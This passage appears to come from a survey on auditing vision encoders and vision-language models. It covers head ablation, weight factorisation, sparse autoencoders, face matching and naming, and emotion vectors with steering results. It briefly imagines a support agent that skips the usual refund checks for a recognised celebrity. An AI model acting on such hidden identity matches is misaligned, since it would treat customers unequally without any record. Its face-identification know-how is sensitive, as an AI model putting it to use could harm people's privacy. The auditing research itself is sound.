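Age bias was harder to locate. Ablating three heads selected for age lowered the average V for age only from 0.224 to 0.222. The largest age gap was among guards, whom CLIP recognised in 89.3% of photos of young people and 44.8% of photos of older people. Ablation slightly widened this gap, but there were only 29 photos of older guards, so a single photo shifts CLIP's accuracy on them by more than three points. The information about age may be spread over many heads, or the phrases used to select the heads may have led to the wrong ones, so the result isn't evidence that CLIP holds little information about age.

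The study concentrated on heads in the last four layers, but earlier heads can also affect the answer indirectly by passing information to later ones. Applying the method to an agent would take extra work, because the language model usually receives a separate vector for each image patch instead of CLIP's summary vector. The auditor would have to split those patch vectors into head contributions and check that the text labels still fit.

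### Reading concepts from the weights

The labels for the heads also depend on the photos. If none of them shows a wheelchair, a head that responds to wheelchairs may get some other label. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, avoid the problem by using no images at all. Their method, SITH, works on the matrix W from the formula above and factorises it:

W = U Σ Vᵀ

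Each column of U is a direction that the head reads from the patches, and the matching column of V is the direction it writes in response. Σ holds the strength of each pair. In CLIP ViT-L-14 every head has 64 pairs, so the auditor has 4,096 writing directions to inspect in the last four layers.

SITH describes each writing direction as a weighted sum of a few entries from ConceptNet, a large vocabulary of everyday concepts. It adds one concept at a time, favouring those that match the unexplained part of the direction and are similar in meaning to the concepts already chosen. For one direction in layer 20, it chose "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". This direction seems to represent pairs of any kind, although an auditor searching for words about people would find "two girls" in its description.

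Gentile and colleagues tested the descriptions by replacing the final layer's writing directions with versions rebuilt from the chosen concepts, and CLIP's classification accuracy hardly changed. They also removed directions about backgrounds from a model classifying birds photographed in misleading surroundings. This raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 47.9% to 70.6%, while removing random directions lowered it to 45.1%.

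The evidence is weaker for concepts involving people. The team suppressed directions related to nudity and violence, then measured how often a search with an unsafe query returned the matching safe result in the top ten. The rate rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. One possible reason for the small gains is that the feed-forward layers, which SITH doesn't examine, also encode these concepts. The method also relies on CLIP's text encoder, so it can't label directions in DINO.

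SITH can also describe what fine-tuning changed, if the auditor has the weights from before and after. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on photos of pets, subtracted the old W from the new one, and found directions described by phrases such as "english bulldog". The original directions barely changed. An auditor could use the same subtraction to check whether a developer's training had strengthened directions about people. But the fine-tuning datasets were small and narrow, and the original directions may not persist through the much heavier retraining that Qwen3-VL's encoder went through.

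### What a sparse autoencoder does

A single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things. An encoder can represent more concepts than its vectors have entries by using overlapping directions for different concepts, so each entry helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate these concepts. It represents each vector using a few active features out of many, so auditors can inspect the features one by one.

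The autoencoder takes a vector v from the encoder and computes a value for every feature, then uses those values to rebuild the vector:

z = max(0, A(v − b))

v̂ = Dz + c

A, D, b and c are learned. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the corresponding entry of z is how active that feature is. If a "child" feature has direction d and a value of 3 on some patch, it adds 3d to the rebuilt vector. Training minimises

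L = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σₖ zₖ

The first term penalises differences between the rebuilt vector and the original. The second penalises total feature activity, which pushes most features to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the rebuilt vector less accurate. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the K largest feature values.

Training needs no labels, only vectors from a large set of images. The auditor then names each feature by looking at the images that activate it most, much as Goh and colleagues named neurons.

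### Selecting features for a social group

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, used sparse autoencoders to find and switch off features tied to gender, age and race. Their method, DeBiasLens, trains an autoencoder on the encoder's last layer, using face photos without demographic labels. The autoencoder has eight times as many features as the layer's output vector has entries. Training penalizes reconstruction error for feature sets of several sizes, so a small number of features must approximate the vector and the rest refine it.

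DeBiasLens then uses group labels to choose a feature for each group, such as women. It lists the features that are active in at least 90% of the group's photos, drops any that also reach 90% in another group, and takes the remaining feature with the highest average activity. This rule can select a feature that barely distinguishes the groups. For example, a feature active in 91% of photos of women and 89% of photos of men would count as specific to women.

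To switch a feature off, DeBiasLens sets its value to zero, rebuilds the vector and mixes the result with the original:

v′ = α v̂ + (1 − α) v

with α = 0.6 in the main experiments. An and colleagues used CLIP to search 10,954 face photos with neutral prompts about occupations, activities and character, and scored how unevenly the top 1,000 results were divided between men and women. A score of 0 means an even split. With the intervention on the image encoder of a large CLIP model, the score for occupations fell from 31.5 to 20.4. In a smaller CLIP model it fell from 33.5 to 21.5, but the score for activities didn't improve.

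The comparison with random features changes what these results mean. The table gives the scores for the smaller CLIP model at α = 0.6, where lower is better:

| Features switched off | Gender imbalance | Age imbalance | Racial imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.1 | 95.8 | 61.0 |
| Gender | 13.9 | 95.6 | 60.9 |
| Age | 13.8 | 83.2 | 59.1 |
| Race | 14.0 | 94.9 | 55.8 |

Switching off the gender features improved gender balance hardly more than switching off random ones, so most of the improvement seems to come from mixing in the rebuilt vector. The rebuilt vector loses a lot of other information. When it fully replaced the original (α = 1), CLIP's accuracy on an easy ten-class object test fell from 99.5% to 59.1%. An autoencoder trained on faces is unlikely to have learned many features for anything else in a screenshot or a kitchen. An auditor who wants to know what one feature does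 can more safely subtract only that feature's contribution from the original vector.

The age and race features did have effects of their own. An and colleagues also found that 10 of the 25 age features they examined were skewed towards one gender, so a feature labelled "older" may partly represent older men. The head audit found the opposite pattern, with gender easier to locate than age. The two studies used different CLIP models and tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict. Information about age could be spread over many heads and still form a few directions that an autoencoder can find.

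An and colleagues also switched off gender features in InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model, and asked it about the skills, occupations and moods of people in photos. The share of questions on which its "yes" answers differed significantly between men and women fell by 40–50%, but the model lost some general ability. On a second test, where the right answer was often that the picture didn't contain enough information, switching off gender features raised accuracy from 83.8% to 86.7% on the gender questions and from 43.1% to 47.5% on the age questions. Since the gain was larger on age, the intervention may have made the model more likely to answer "cannot be determined" in general. Switching off random features in InternVL2 would help test this.

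### How far an auditor can trust the features

An autoencoder can rebuild vectors accurately without producing features that people understand. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on patch vectors from DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. The autoencoders accounted for 89–99% of the variation in the vectors. To measure how understandable the features were, the team gave a language model captions of image regions and a feature's activity in each region, and had it guess what the feature represented. The model then used its guess to predict the feature's activity on other images. The average correlation between predicted and real activity ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the autoencoder, the encoder and the dataset.

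The low scores may exaggerate the problem. The language model had only captions to work from, so it missed any detail the captions left out. One of the three types of autoencoder also wasn't very sparse, with about half its features active at a time. The sparsest type, with fewer than 1% active, scored between 0.28 and 0.43. Chiaburu and colleagues checked the method against human judgements and found a correlation of 0.62, but this came from only two features and 14 images, and the confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. They also found that their score didn't correlate strongly with any of the usual measures of feature quality, so a good result on one of those measures is weak evidence that the features are meaningful.

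Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features with labels people had given to photos of birds and everyday scenes. For each label, such as a spotted breast, they looked for up to three features that together were active on the images with that label. These features matched the labels much less well than a linear probe did on the same vectors. Searching through features can reveal concepts that nobody planned to look for, but if the search finds no "child" feature, a probe may still find the concept.

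The team also made matched images with an image editor, for example by changing a bird's breast from plain to spotted. The features for "spotted" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off. The score is

T = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

where each Δ is the average change in whether the matched features are active. If the "spotted" features go from active in 10% of images to 70%, and the "plain" features from 80% to 30%, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1.

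With one common type of autoencoder, which keeps only the K largest values, the features matched the bird labels better as their number grew to 2,048. Their response to edits peaked at a much smaller number and then fell sharply. A feature can therefore correlate with a label in ordinary photos without responding to the trait itself. Klotz and colleagues recommend a moderate number of features, but the best number for traits of people could be different. An auditor could test this with photos of the same person edited to look different ages.

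Even an accurate label doesn't show which part of an image a feature relies on. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) give the example of a "dog" feature that may respond to the whole animal or to a patch of fur. They crop an image twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, and compare where the feature is active in the area the crops share. A feature that depends on local detail stays in place, while one that reflects the whole scene can move to a different patch even though the shared pixels are identical. If a "child" feature in the home robot's encoder moves in this way, the auditor can't use its location on the image grid to determine where the child is. The feature may also be responding to toys or a playroom.

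Retraining is a harder test, because an autoencoder started from a different random seed learns a different set of features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer and paired each sampled feature with the one in another autoencoder whose direction was most similar, using each feature only once. Li then removed the two features separately and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output, δ₁ and δ₂:

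ε = Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖²

A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. The test covered three settings, with 2,560 pairs in each:

| Encoder and layer | Number of features | Pairs that passed | Sampled features that passed in all four other autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
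| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

None of the pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used autoencoders with random directions, so the agreement isn't due to chance. One explanation for the failures is that a single feature in one autoencoder had split into several in another. Li tested this by replacing the matched feature with a combination of up to eight features, and hardly any more pairs passed.

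The features came from autoencoders trained on just 4,000 everyday photos, and Li sampled the features without regard to what they represented. Features about people may recur more or less often than these did. An auditor who finds a "child" feature can check whether it recurs by training several autoencoders on the same vectors. A version of Li's test that needs less compute compares what the two features add at the autoencoder's layer, without running the rest of the encoder. It gave the wrong answer for at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs in any setting. For the home robot, the stronger check is to remove the feature and its matches one at a time and see whether the arm's path changes in the same way.

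## What encoders represent about a person's identity

CLIP has a neuron for Donald Trump but none for most other people, so an auditor can't test for identity just by looking for person neurons. It also helps to separate four abilities: detecting a face in the corner of a customer's page, matching it to another photo of the same customer, linking it to a name, and writing the name. A model can match two photos of a stranger without knowing the person's name, and it can link a face to a name without ever writing it.

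### Registering that a face is present

People often see faces in electrical outlets or wood grain while knowing that nobody is there. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, used photos of such objects to test whether a model that answers "human" is responding to a face. They took 400 face-like regions that people had read as an animal, a cartoon or something else non-human. For each region they made three controls: a background crop from the same photo, the region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a patch of the region's average colour. Six models then had to choose between human, animal, cartoon, alien and other, with "human" defined as "a human face". The table shows how often they chose "human", in per cent:

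| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Average colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 |
| Vision transformer without text | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar results in the first column, but only LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" less often when the face was removed. Qwen2-VL called every blank patch human, and when the team asked it to describe 20 of them, it described a person each time. It gave the same answers with no image, so the answers came from the language model and the wording of the question.

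CLIP's results have a different cause. It returns whichever category text fits the image best, and "none of the above" doesn't describe anything an image could look like. When Chen and colleagues gave each category four texts, including concrete descriptions of things that aren't faces, both CLIP models chose "human" more often for the face-like regions than for any control. Rewording the prompt made LLaVA-1.5 worse. When they told it that the crop might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include such patterns, it answered "human" for at least 96% of the images of every kind, including blank patches.

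Many account pages show a plain coloured circle when a customer has no photo, and an agent built on a model like Qwen2-VL might report seeing a person in it. But the test used isolated crops and fairly small, older models. It also measured the models' answers rather than the encoders' vectors, so the encoders may separate faces from blank patches even when the answers don't. An auditor could check this with a probe for faces, using shuffled and blank patches as controls.

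### Matching two photos of one person

To match faces, researchers compare the encoder's vectors for two photos using cosine similarity, and call the pair a match if the similarity reaches a threshold τ. Two rates describe the result:

true match rate = same-person pairs at or above τ / all same-person pairs

false match rate = different-person pairs at or above τ / all different-person pairs

Lowering τ raises both rates, so a true match rate means little without the false match rate. If the vectors contained no information about identity, the two rates would be about equal.

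*Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) tested 41 models this way without training any of them on faces. OpenCLIP-H/14, an openly trained version of CLIP, had the best result on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of photos from the internet. Its true match rate was 96.77% at a false match rate of 1%, which means it accepted about 2,903 of the test's 3,000 same-person pairs and about 30 of its 3,000 different-person pairs.

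Harder photos lowered the scores sharply. These are true match rates in per cent, all at a 1% false match rate:

| Encoder | Labeled Faces in the Wild | Same people, larger differences in pose | Photos 5 years apart | Photos 30 years apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-H/14 | 96.77 | 35.67 | 58.23 | 20.83 |
| BLIP-2 (6.7B version) | 96.27 | 43.33 | 63.33 | 16.40 |
| CLIP-L/14, 336 pixels | 91.73 | 33.67 | 64.40 | 21.03 |
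| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 91.73 | 33.67 | 64.47 | 21.23 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.50 | 7.17 | 11.27 | 1.93 |
| DINOv2-Large | 31.30 | 5.10 | 13.17 | 1.40 |

The highest rate any model achieved fell from 64.47% at an age gap of five years to 54.03% at ten, 34.87% at twenty and 21.23% at thirty. An encoder that easily matches two recent photos of a customer may therefore fail to match either to an old one.

LLaVA-1.5 scored almost the same as CLIP-L/14 because it uses a frozen CLIP encoder, so in this case a finding about a public encoder carries over to a vision-language model. The face-matching results don't include SigLIP, which is more common in current agents. The low score for DINOv2 is only weak evidence that it lacks identity information, because cosine similarity uses the whole vector. Differences in pose and lighting can outweigh a few directions that distinguish people, but a trained probe might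 still find those directions.

Dedicated face recognition models, which are trained on face photos labelled by identity to tell people apart, do much better than general encoders. A second study, *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025), compared the two on five groups of 10,000 people, at a false match rate of 0.01%. AdaFace, a dedicated model, had a true match rate of 99.29%, while the best general encoder, from BLIP-2, reached 50.21%.

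The stricter false match rate matters when the system compares a photo with many people. If a company has photos of 100,000 customers, a new photo would wrongly match about 1,000 of them at a 1% false match rate and about 10 at 0.01%. The home robot has an easier task because, with four people in the household, a 1% rate means that at most about 4% of visitors would wrongly match one of them.

General encoders also use what surrounds the face. When Sony and colleagues widened the crop on Labeled Faces in the Wild from 112 to 250 pixels to include hair, ears and shoulders, OpenCLIP-H/14's true match rate rose from 64.97% to 81.73% at a 0.01% false match rate. BLIP-2's rose from 78.85% to 82.04% with a medium crop, then fell to 41.92% with the widest. AdaFace, which was trained on tightly cropped faces, fell from 99.09% to 77.31% with the widest crop. A match by a general encoder may therefore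 depend partly on hairstyle, clothing or a shared background. To measure how much it depends on the face, the auditor needs photos of each person taken on different occasions.

These benchmarks gave the encoder a whole image of one face, while the support agent's profile photo may get only nine visual tokens, so matching from a screenshot is probably harder. *Parametric Multimodal User Memory* (2026) ran a test closer to an agent's situation, using a vision-language model's own visual tokens on photos of 20 people at different ages. The tokens gave a recall of 0.54, against 0.81 for ArcFace, another dedicated face-recognition model. The paper calls vision-language models "weak identity encoders", but 0.54 is still far better than guessing among 20 people.

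### Linking a face to a name

CLIP's training captions often name the people in the photos, so training can place a celebrity's face near the celebrity's name. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) measured this in *Unmasking Face Embeddings* by comparing each photo's vector with the text vectors of 500 celebrity names and choosing the closest name. The closest name was correct for 88.7% of photos with CLIP, 70.1% with MetaCLIP and 47.0% with SigLIP, against 0.2% by chance. The test used small versions of all three encoders.

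The study's main experiment started from dedicated face recognition models, which learn without any text. The team converted a face vector a into CLIP's space with a single linear map:

c̃ = (a − μₐ)W + μ_c

Here μₐ and μ_c are the average vectors in the two spaces, and W is the matrix that brings the converted vectors closest to CLIP's own vectors for the same photos. The researchers fitted W on 350 people and tested it on 150 others. With the best face model, this method named the person correctly in 63.0% of photos, compared with 0.1% for a random matrix. The face model supplied the information that distinguishes people, and CLIP supplied the names. A company that stores face vectors only for matching may therefore be able to name some of the people.

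Identifying people from photos works mainly for those who appear often on the web. Rubab and colleagues used the number of photos a person has in Labeled Faces in the Wild as a rough measure of fame. They found that CLIP named the person in 16.0% of photos of people with one photo in the dataset, and in 87.1% of photos of people with more than 50. Most of the company's customers would be no more famous than the people with one photo.

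Choosing the closest name in a list also misidentifies anyone who isn't on it. The team removed half the test celebrities from the list and set a threshold at which only 1% of photos of the removed people were wrongly named. CLIP still named 55.5% of photos of the remaining celebrities correctly, though this varied a lot between splits of the data, and SigLIP named 21.0%. An agent could link a face to the wrong name, and an auditor who tests only celebrities would miss this.

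The language model inside a vision-language model can store much of the link between a face and facts about the person. In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on profiles of people, then showed it a photo and asked questions such as where the person lives. When they swapped in someone else's photo, the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the activity from the original photo one part of the model at a time, a variant of swapping tokens between matched images. The right answer's probability recovered most when they restored the feed-forward parts of layers 7 to 12 at the visual token positions. When the question gave the person's name instead of a photo, recovery peaked in layers 0 to 5. Copying only the fine-tuned feed-forward weights into the original model achieved about 80% of the recovery from copying both the feed-forward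 and attention weights, so the facts were stored mainly in the feed-forward weights. An auditor who checks only the encoder would miss this link. However, the model learned these identities through fine-tuning, and a model may store celebrities it learned about in pretraining differently.

Names can also become readable in the visual tokens as the language model processes them. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-choosing step to a vector from an earlier layer. In Gemma 3 12B, one visual token from a picture of the singer Jungkook decoded to unrelated words up to about layer 30, then to "Jungkook" at about layer 34, and later to "BTS", the name of his group. The logit lens can miss information in early layers, so the name may have been decodable earlier.

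A model that identifies a subject early doesn't necessarily make good use of the identity. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) reports that a model that identified the subject of a picture at an early layer didn't use the layers that remained to recall facts about it.

### Comparing answers with hidden layers

Shahgir and colleagues also measured how much information about faces goes missing between a model's hidden layers and its answers. They showed a model one marked face and four candidates, and asked which candidate was the same person. The model answered either directly or after writing out its reasoning. Separately, the researchers compared the visual tokens inside the language model and picked the candidate whose tokens were most similar to those of the marked face. This comparison needs no trained probe. Guessing would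 be right 25% of the time, and the table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Faces | Direct answer | Answer after reasoning | Comparison of hidden vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Celebrities it could name | 77.1 | 59.2 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | AI-generated strangers | 41.1 | 37.4 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Celebrities it could name | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | AI-generated strangers | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |
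| Gemma 3 12B | Celebrities it could name | 50.4 | 48.6 | 51.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | AI-generated strangers | 36.5 | 34.2 | 42.1 |

The small Qwen model's vectors distinguished strangers much better than its answers did, and writing out its reasoning didn't improve its answers. The gap was only about eight points in the larger Qwen model and six in Gemma. An auditor who judged the small model by its answers would underestimate how well it can tell people apart.

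The vector scores come from each model's best layer, which makes the gap look somewhat larger than it would with a layer chosen in advance. The test used only 8 to 11 celebrities per model, all of them East Asian men, the group whose celebrities the models had recognised most consistently. All the test pictures came from an image generator, so results could differ for real photos.

Some models fail to name people because they haven't learned which name goes with which face. Shahgir and colleagues showed InternVL3.5-14B four pictures each of 21 celebrities. It reliably named Barack Obama and Donald Trump, named Cristiano Ronaldo once, and failed on the other 18. Most of its failures were wrong names, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo" for Lionel Messi. Wrong names are evidence of a missing link between face and name, whereas a refusal could have another cause.

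### Refusing to say the name

Developers train many models to decline when a user asks who is in a photo. A typical encoder processes the image without receiving the user's question, so it produces the same vectors for a screenshot whether the user asks "who is this?" or "what is the order number?" The rule to decline affects what the language model writes after it receives those vectors, but doesn't require the model to remove the person's identity from them.

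A model's refusal to identify someone doesn't prove that its encoder represents that person's identity. The model may refuse to identify anyone, including people it couldn't name. A developer could also blur faces before the encoder receives them, or train the encoder with the rest of the model in a way that weakens identity information.

Refusals are common enough to distort a test that relies on models' answers. In *MMPB*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave models photos or a description of a person under a made-up label, then asked questions such as whether that person appeared in a new picture. Answering didn't require anyone's real name, yet up to 2,237 of the 7,501 questions about people got evasive answers. They counted only answers that matched known refusal phrases, which left out cases where Claude 3.7 Sonnet described the picture instead of answering.

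When asked, GPT-4o replied that it was declining rather than unable, but that reply is not a measurement of its vectors. The second study by Sony and colleagues gives better evidence about matching. They gave GPT-4o 200 pairs of photos from Labeled Faces in the Wild, half of which AdaFace had misjudged, and asked whether each pair showed the same person. It was right about all 200, but only 116 when the prompt included AdaFace's score and verdict. GPT-4o can therefore match faces that it might decline to discuss under another prompt, although it may have seen these widely used photos in training. The result doesn't show whether it links a face to a name while refusing to give one.

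No published study seems to have examined a model's hidden layers while it refuses to name someone, so the claim that the name is still represented there is plausible but untested. An auditor could test it on an open model that refuses. A probe trained on labelled photos of 50 celebrities, and tested on new photos of them that the model refused to identify, would show whether the vectors distinguish those people. It wouldn't show that the model links them to their names, because the auditor supplied the names as labels. To test that, the auditor could use the logit lens or compare the visual tokens with the model's own vectors for the names.

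The prompt also affects whether a model's hidden states group images by person. *AIM* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the hidden states of fine-tuned models clustered by person when the questions were about identity, but by question type when they were about what was visible. An auditor should therefore repeat the test while the agent does its ordinary task.

The closest measured parallel comes from unlearning, which changes a model's weights to make it forget something. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-VL models about 60 invented people, then tried to make them forget five, in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* One method cut the 4B model's accuracy on direct questions about those five from 98.6% to 44.8%. On questions that combined clues such as photos and relationships, its accuracy went from 71.1% to 75.6%, a difference of two questions out of 45. The model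 had stopped giving many of the facts when asked directly but could still work out who was involved.

Another method removed identity more deeply, bringing the 8B model close to its original level on the combined questions, but correct direct answers about the people it was meant to remember fell from 100% to 62.8%. Unlearning changes a model more deliberately than refusal training does. If identity often remains after unlearning, it could easily remain after refusal training, though this is an inference from one kind of training to another.

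*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) found that GPT and Gemini models refused over 90% of requests to compare people's sexual orientation from photos, but still edited photos to make people look "gay" or "straight". This shows that the models can draw a stereotype, but not that they can detect anyone's actual orientation.

### What an agent could do with an unspoken match

A support agent that recognizes a famous customer might approve their refund without the usual checks, or send the case to a supervisor. A home robot might hand a cup to someone who lives there but, with a visitor, put the cup down and wait for them to step back. These are only possibilities, because none of the studies above linked an identity match to an agent's click or a robot's movement.

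An agent could recognise a celebrity on first sight because the model's weights link the celebrity's face to a name. The encoder keeps no record of the ordinary customers it has processed, so the agent can recognise a returning customer only if an earlier screenshot is still in its context or it has a stored photo or vector. *Parametric Multimodal User Memory* describes a memory of this kind, in which a face vector from a dedicated encoder retrieves a marker that the language model can read. An auditor should check whether the agent has a similar memory. The law may treat the stored vectors as biometric data.

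Recognition could also affect other judgements about a person. A model that has learned an actor's birth date could estimate the actor's age without using how old the face looks. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (2026), a study of age estimation, checks for recognition by asking the model for the person's name. If the photo has no name label to check the answer against, the study asks the model in a separate conversation whether the photo shows the person it named. An auditor can use the same check to separate test photos of people the model recognises from those of people it doesn't, then put both on otherwise identical account pages and compare the agent's clicks. If the model refuses to give names, the auditor has to sort the photos by fame instead.

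## What encoders represent about emotion

An auditor can usually check whether a label names the right person in a photo, but emotion labels are harder to check. If a customer is pressing their lips together in a profile photo, one annotator may choose "angry" and another "neutral", and the customer may have felt neither.

### The expression, the label and the feeling

An auditor has to distinguish between the expression on a person's face, the label annotators gave it, and what the person felt. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that researchers have mixed up questions about these by treating expressions as direct readouts of feeling.

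*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) distinguishes labels for the emotion an actor performs on instruction, the emotion listeners perceive, and the emotion a speaker reports feeling. Even if every listener agrees, their labels record only what they perceive. The same applies to labels for faces. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) complain in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* that researchers often call agreement between observers "accuracy".

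Observers may not agree much either. For *Chehre* (2026), a dataset of expressions that people made in response to emojis, 1,242 participants at one university picked the label that best described each video. Their agreement was 0.305 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement may be higher when people choose from a few basic emotions. *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026) gives each face a mixture of emotions instead of a single label, but acknowledges that no ground truth exists to check the mixtures against.

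### The dispute over reading feelings from faces

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on facial expressions of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for anyone to infer the feeling from the face. Most studies also don't report how often people make an expression without feeling the matching emotion.

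To infer anger from a scowl, an observer needs to know how often people scowl when they are angry and how often they scowl when they are not. Barrett says people scowl in about 25% of angry episodes, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Suppose the home robot observes someone at 1,000 moments, and the person is angry at 100 of them and scowls at 25 of those 100. If the person also scowls at 5% of the other 900 moments, perhaps while concentrating, that adds 45 scowls. Only 25 of the 70 scowls, or 36%, would then accompany anger.

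Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies that measured both emotion and expression. The average co-occurrence was 0.13 for full expressions and 0.23 when partial expressions were counted too. The intensity of the reported emotion correlated with the intensity of the expression at 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions don't reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

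A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It notes that the association is larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported in personality and social psychology, and argues that the original analysis left out studies that would have made the association larger. Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the numbers with. A correlation of 0.30 means that one intensity accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other (0.30² = 0.09), which is a respectable result for a theory about people in general but a poor basis for judging what one customer feels.

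Other evidence suggests that faces carry some information about feelings. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analyzed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and found that expressions predicted at least 12 dimensions of reported experience, though individuals differed enormously. The amount of information seems to depend on the emotion. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, automated scores of people's faces correlated strongly with how much joy they reported, but not with how much sadness. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports that context matters too, since people judged the same photos differently once they knew the situation the actor was portraying.

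A probe trained on annotators' labels therefore measures apparent emotion, meaning the emotion that people like the annotators would see in the face. It could predict apparent emotion very accurately and still reveal little about what the customer feels, especially since people often pose for profile photos. Apparent emotion is still worth auditing, because if the support agent treats angry-looking customers with suspicion, it will also be suspicious of a calm customer whose heavy brow makes them look angry.

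### Computing an emotion vector

In September 2026, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, published a detailed study of apparent emotion inside three vision-language models: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3, each with about 8 billion parameters. They collected examples of the six emotions above, plus neutral examples, from seven sources:

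- three sets of short stories, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-VL
- two sets of real face photos, AffectNet and RAF-DB
- AI-generated portraits
- AI-generated scenes with an emotional atmosphere

For each image, the team averaged the visual tokens at layer 24 of the language model, about two-thirds of the way through. For each story, they averaged the vectors of the words from the 50th token onwards. They then averaged over all examples of an emotion e from one source to get μₑ, and subtracted the mean of the six emotions:

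dₑ = μₑ − (μ₁ + … + μ₆) / 6

This removes whatever the six sets have in common, such as the fact that they all show faces. The neutral examples also vary, for instance in lighting or pose, so the team found the main directions of that variation (enough to cover half of it) and removed them from dₑ:

vₑ = (dₑ − UUᵀdₑ) / ‖dₑ − UUᵀdₑ‖

The columns of U are the directions to remove, and dividing a vector by its length gives it length 1. The result is six vectors for each model and source.

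To check that the AffectNet vectors matched their labels, the researchers ranked 3,999 new AffectNet photos by their similarity to each vector. Depending on the model, 84–92% of the top 50 photos for happiness and 38–60% of the top 50 for anger had the right label, compared with about 12.5% by chance. Qwen3-VL's vectors correctly classified 51.4% of all the photos of the six emotions, and the model classified 47.6% correctly when asked directly. These vectors revealed little more than the model's answers did, unlike the small Qwen model's vectors for strangers' faces.

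The vectors may also encode other traits of the people in the photos. Xing and colleagues found that, at layer 18, Qwen3-VL's anger vector made words for a suit and for family roles more likely, and its surprise vector made a word for "baby" more likely. AffectNet may contain many photos of angry men in suits and of surprised babies, so erasing "surprise" could also remove some information about apparent age.

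### Similar effects from different directions

Vectors from stories and images for the same emotion pointed in rather different directions. Within each model, their cosine similarity averaged only 0.15 to 0.31 across 36 combinations of sources and models. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is small but unlikely to be accidental.

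However, the six emotions were often arranged similarly in the story vectors and the image vectors. The team found a rotation that aligned five of the story vectors with their image vectors, then applied it to the sixth. For AffectNet and the generated images, the similarity for the sixth emotion averaged 0.29 to 0.53, and was clearly higher than with shuffled labels in all 27 comparisons. Fitting the rotation to all six emotions would have been misleading, because it gave a similarity of 0.86 even when random vectors replaced the image vectors.

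The steering tests measured whether the vectors affected the models' answers. While a model processed a new face photo, the researchers added an emotion vector to every visual token at the chosen layer (layer 23 in Ministral-3), usually scaled to half the average length of the vectors there. They asked "How does this person feel?" and recorded the probability of each emotion word. The table shows how many times more likely the added emotion typically became on AffectNet photos, converted from the average change in log-probability:

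| Model | Vector from face photos | Vector from stories | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 143 | 118 | 1.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 8.9 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| Ministral-3 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

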